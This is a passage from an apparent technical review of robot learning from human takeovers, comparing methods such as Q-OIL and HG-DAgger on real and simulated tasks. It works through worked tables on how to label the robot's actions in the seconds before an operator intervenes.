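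When four people supervised the six ranked methods, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers than the others. HG-DAgger learned something but copied poor corrections along with good ones. RLIF didn't learn the tasks in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available, so the test favours methods that learn quickly.

One person then supervised a real robot arm in three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. On a two-armed robot with a large pretrained policy, the researchers compared Q-OIL with the same kind of learner without the bonus:

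| | Bottle into a backpack's side pocket | Pouring coffee beans from a test tube |
|---|---|---|
| Success with Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 70% of 10 trials |
| Success without the bonus | 0% of 30 trials | 30% of 10 trials |
| Human share of training, Q-OIL | 18% | 11% |
| Human share of training, without the bonus | 25% | 24% |

Chance in the trials could explain the difference with the coffee beans, but the difference with the bottle is too large for that. However, each method seems to have been trained only once per task, and a second training run might have gone differently.

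A simulated test with supervisors of varying skill supports the reasoning behind Q-OIL. Most methods, including HG-DAgger, did well when the supervisor was perfect, but Q-OIL's lead grew as the supervisor's skill fell. Copying the supervisor is therefore a reasonable strategy when the supervisor is skilled.

Q-OIL doesn't model delay, but late takeovers harm it less than they harm a method that only copies the person. The task reward doesn't depend on when the person acted, so the robot can use the reward to learn that drifting from 2 to 6 cm makes success less likely. This requires a reliable way to detect success and enough attempts to learn from.

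### What to do with the seconds before a takeover

The gripper example shows how these methods treat the period before a takeover. As before, the gripper drifts away from the line at 5 cm/s. The operator objects when it is 2 cm off, takes over at 6 cm, and then moves it back at a speed in cm/s equal to twice the remaining error in cm. The table shows what three treatments would put into the training data. Speeds are in cm/s, and a plus sign means movement away from the line.

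| Error | What the operator would want | Discard the last 0.8 s | Shift the operator's actions back 0.8 s | Interpolate back to 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | −4 | Nothing | −12 | +5 |
| 3 cm | −6 | Nothing | −8.0 | +0.8 |
| 4 cm | −8 | Nothing | −5.4 | −3.5 |
| 5 cm | −10 | Nothing | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| 6 cm | −12 | −12 | −2.4 | −12 |

Shifting the whole sequence of commands back in time gives the worst labels, because it pairs the strongest command with the smallest error. The operator's first command is the strongest, since the error is largest when they take over, and their later commands get weaker as the gripper returns. With these labels, the robot would learn to respond strongly to errors of 2 cm and weakly to errors of 6 cm. A constant shift suits ratings and button presses, which judge something that has already happened, but not steering commands, which respond to a situation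 that the operator is changing.

Linear interpolation, a simple form of backtracking, gets the order right but assumes that the robot's action was still correct at 2 cm. The labels therefore keep the gripper drifting outwards until about 3.2 cm, which is better than copying the robot's actions all the way to 6 cm. After 3.2 cm, the correction is in the right direction but too weak.

Discarding adds nothing false to the data, and it tolerates a wrong guess about the delay. A 2 s window, as in Sirius, removes all 1.2 s of drift along with 0.8 s of good motion, which is a small loss when robot data are plentiful. With a 0.5 s window, the learner copies the part of the drift between 2 and 3.5 cm. A window that is too long therefore does less harm than one that is too short. EIL lacks this margin for error because it penalizes everything in the window, including the good motion.

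Reweighting can replace the sharp edge of the window with a gradual one. Suppose the operator's delay averages 0.8 s with a standard deviation of 0.3 s and follows a bell curve. The learner can then weight each of the robot's actions by the probability that the operator had not yet objected to it:

| Error | Time before the takeover | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1.0 s | 0.75 |
| 2 cm | 0.8 s | 0.50 |
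| 3 cm | 0.6 s | 0.25 |
| 4 cm | 0.4 s | 0.09 |
| 5 cm | 0.2 s | 0.02 |

Unlike a fixed window, this uses what the team knows about timing noise. It still can't teach the robot how to return from 3 cm, since it only reduces the influence of bad examples. It also lets some of the drift through, because half the weight remains at 2 cm.

An algorithm can learn from the missing stretch only if it models why the operator takes over. LfDI would compare the drift to 6 cm with stretches that the operator left alone, such as a wobble to 1 cm and back, and learn that larger errors are worse. That would favor turning back at 3 cm, and the policy could adapt the action that the operator demonstrated at 6 cm. But the model has to be right about why the operator took over at that point, and a log recorded at one speed can't be used to tell the slow operator from the tolerant one. LfDI's four levels don't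 distinguish them either, because the gripper is in the same position when either operator takes over. The comparison would still rank the stretches correctly, but it wouldn't show whether 3 cm was acceptable.
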